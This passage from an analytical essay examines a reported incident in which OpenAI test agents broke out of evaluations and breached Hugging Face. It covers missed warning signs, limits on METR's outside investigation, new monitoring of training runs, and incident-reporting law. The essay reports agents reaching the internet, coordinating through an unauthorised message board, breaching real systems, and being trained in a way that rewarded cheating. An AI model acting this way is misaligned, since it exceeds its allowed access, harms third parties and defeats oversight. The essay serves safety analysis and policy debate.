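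The mistake was probably avoidable. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already given reason to expect that models could carry out such an attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not realise what that activity meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. A longer list of threats would not have helped, because the knowledge was already inside the company but had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

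Part of the incident may have been a missed threat. Version 2's category descriptions mention models colluding with the models that oversee them, but not hundreds of separate test runs pooling their work. OpenAI may have considered this elsewhere. If it didn't, a reviewer who asked how isolated agents might communicate could have found a threat that the heading alone did not suggest.

### How far outsiders could check the explanation

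The conclusion that the threat was misjudged rests largely on OpenAI's own account. The outside investigators spent six days at its offices and examined what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not confirm its claims. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why the company limited the scope in this way and did not give the investigators access to the model mainly responsible.

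OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from exceptions noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the research. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

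Root-cause analysis is harder for a model than for ordinary software, where an engineer can often find the faulty code, change it and check that the problem has gone. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, but could say only that this may have contributed to the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need: the ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. That would be the closest equivalent to changing the faulty code, but only the developer can provide the necessary access and computing power.

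### OpenAI's broader approach

After the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI said on 18 August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had already paused some training for two weeks.

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Monitoring all of these runs is a fitting response to a misjudged threat, because the company no longer has to guess which ones are dangerous enough to watch. The monitoring still relies partly on the models' written reasoning, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI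 says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims.

The new system also has a short list of threats. Its automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These categories fit the Hugging Face incident well, but they might not cover a model that approved the same wrong dose in 3,000 hospitals.

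It is also unclear who would be responsible for such a danger. On the disputed break-up of the Preparedness team, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that separate people are now in charge of biological and cyber risks and that no single team has an overview of all the risks. If so, specialists may do better work on each listed domain, but a threat that falls between domains could easily be left with nobody responsible for it.

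### Disclosure and reporting duties for AI

AI developers have readily adopted some of the software industry's disclosure habits. Hugging Face published an account of the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. OpenAI (2026) then announced its involvement, reported the software flaws its agents had found to the vendor, and contributed to Hugging Face's postmortem. Other developers also learned from the disclosure. Axios reported that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

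AI has also led to new headings in the software catalogues. Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, soon after people had demonstrated it publicly. OWASP put it at the top of a new list for applications built on language models in August 2023, and CWE added a heading for it in November 2024. That took about two years, compared with eleven for server-side request forgery. But developers can look for prompt injection in their applications, much as they look for older kinds of injection. No comparable catalogue exists for deciding when a new kind of severe harm from AI should become a risk domain in every developer's framework.

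Governments have begun to require reports of serious incidents. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act has a similar duty, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. To meet these duties, OpenAI says it looks for incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, investigates the root cause, and then decides whether the law requires a report.

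Mandatory reports could reveal patterns that no single developer would notice. But a developer has to recognise an incident before it can report one, and the legal definitions of an incident are another set of categories. The GPT-4o update would count as an incident only if somebody could connect it to serious enough harm. A regulator that wants to learn about missing categories would also need reports of odd or minor events, which companies have little reason to volunteer if each one might lead to a lawsuit. Aviation authorities offer some protection to people who report near misses, and a similar arrangement might work for AI.

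### Harms that leave no time to learn

Learning about threats after release works much better for models that the developer still controls. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within about a day because the model ran on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that contain what it has learned, can't withdraw the model, since anyone may have kept a copy. Software companies can't recall old versions either, but their customers usually want the fix, and once they install it, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw on their machines. If a published model turns out to be good at designing weapons, the person with the old copy may be the attacker, who has no reason to replace it.

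Software threat lists also grew out of many failures that their victims survived. Server-side request forgery had caused years of minor trouble before the Capital One breach. The first clear case of an engineered pandemic could kill more people than any later improvement to the list would save. OpenAI similarly says in version 2 of its framework that new kinds of severe harm may require safeguards even if they have never happened. People can learn some of the same lessons from near misses, with less harm. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", but the signs in May show that a company can fail to recognise such a warning.

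Other harms may recur without anybody noticing. A program that crashes often sends an error report, and a data thief may leave traces, but a fatal wrong dose looks like one more hospital death. Suppose each of the 3,000 hospitals normally has 20 unexpected deaths a year, and the model's mistake adds one. A hospital's total would often vary by four or five through chance alone, so 21 deaths would worry nobody. Across all the hospitals, however, the total would rise from 60,000 to 63,000. If the deaths are independent, that increase is about twelve times the 245 or so by which chance would typically move the total.

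Somebody would have to add up the deaths to see this, and might then attribute them to a bad winter. To identify the model as the cause, investigators would need to compare hospitals that used it with similar ones that didn't, before and after the update. They could do that only if the hospitals had recorded which version they used and when it changed.
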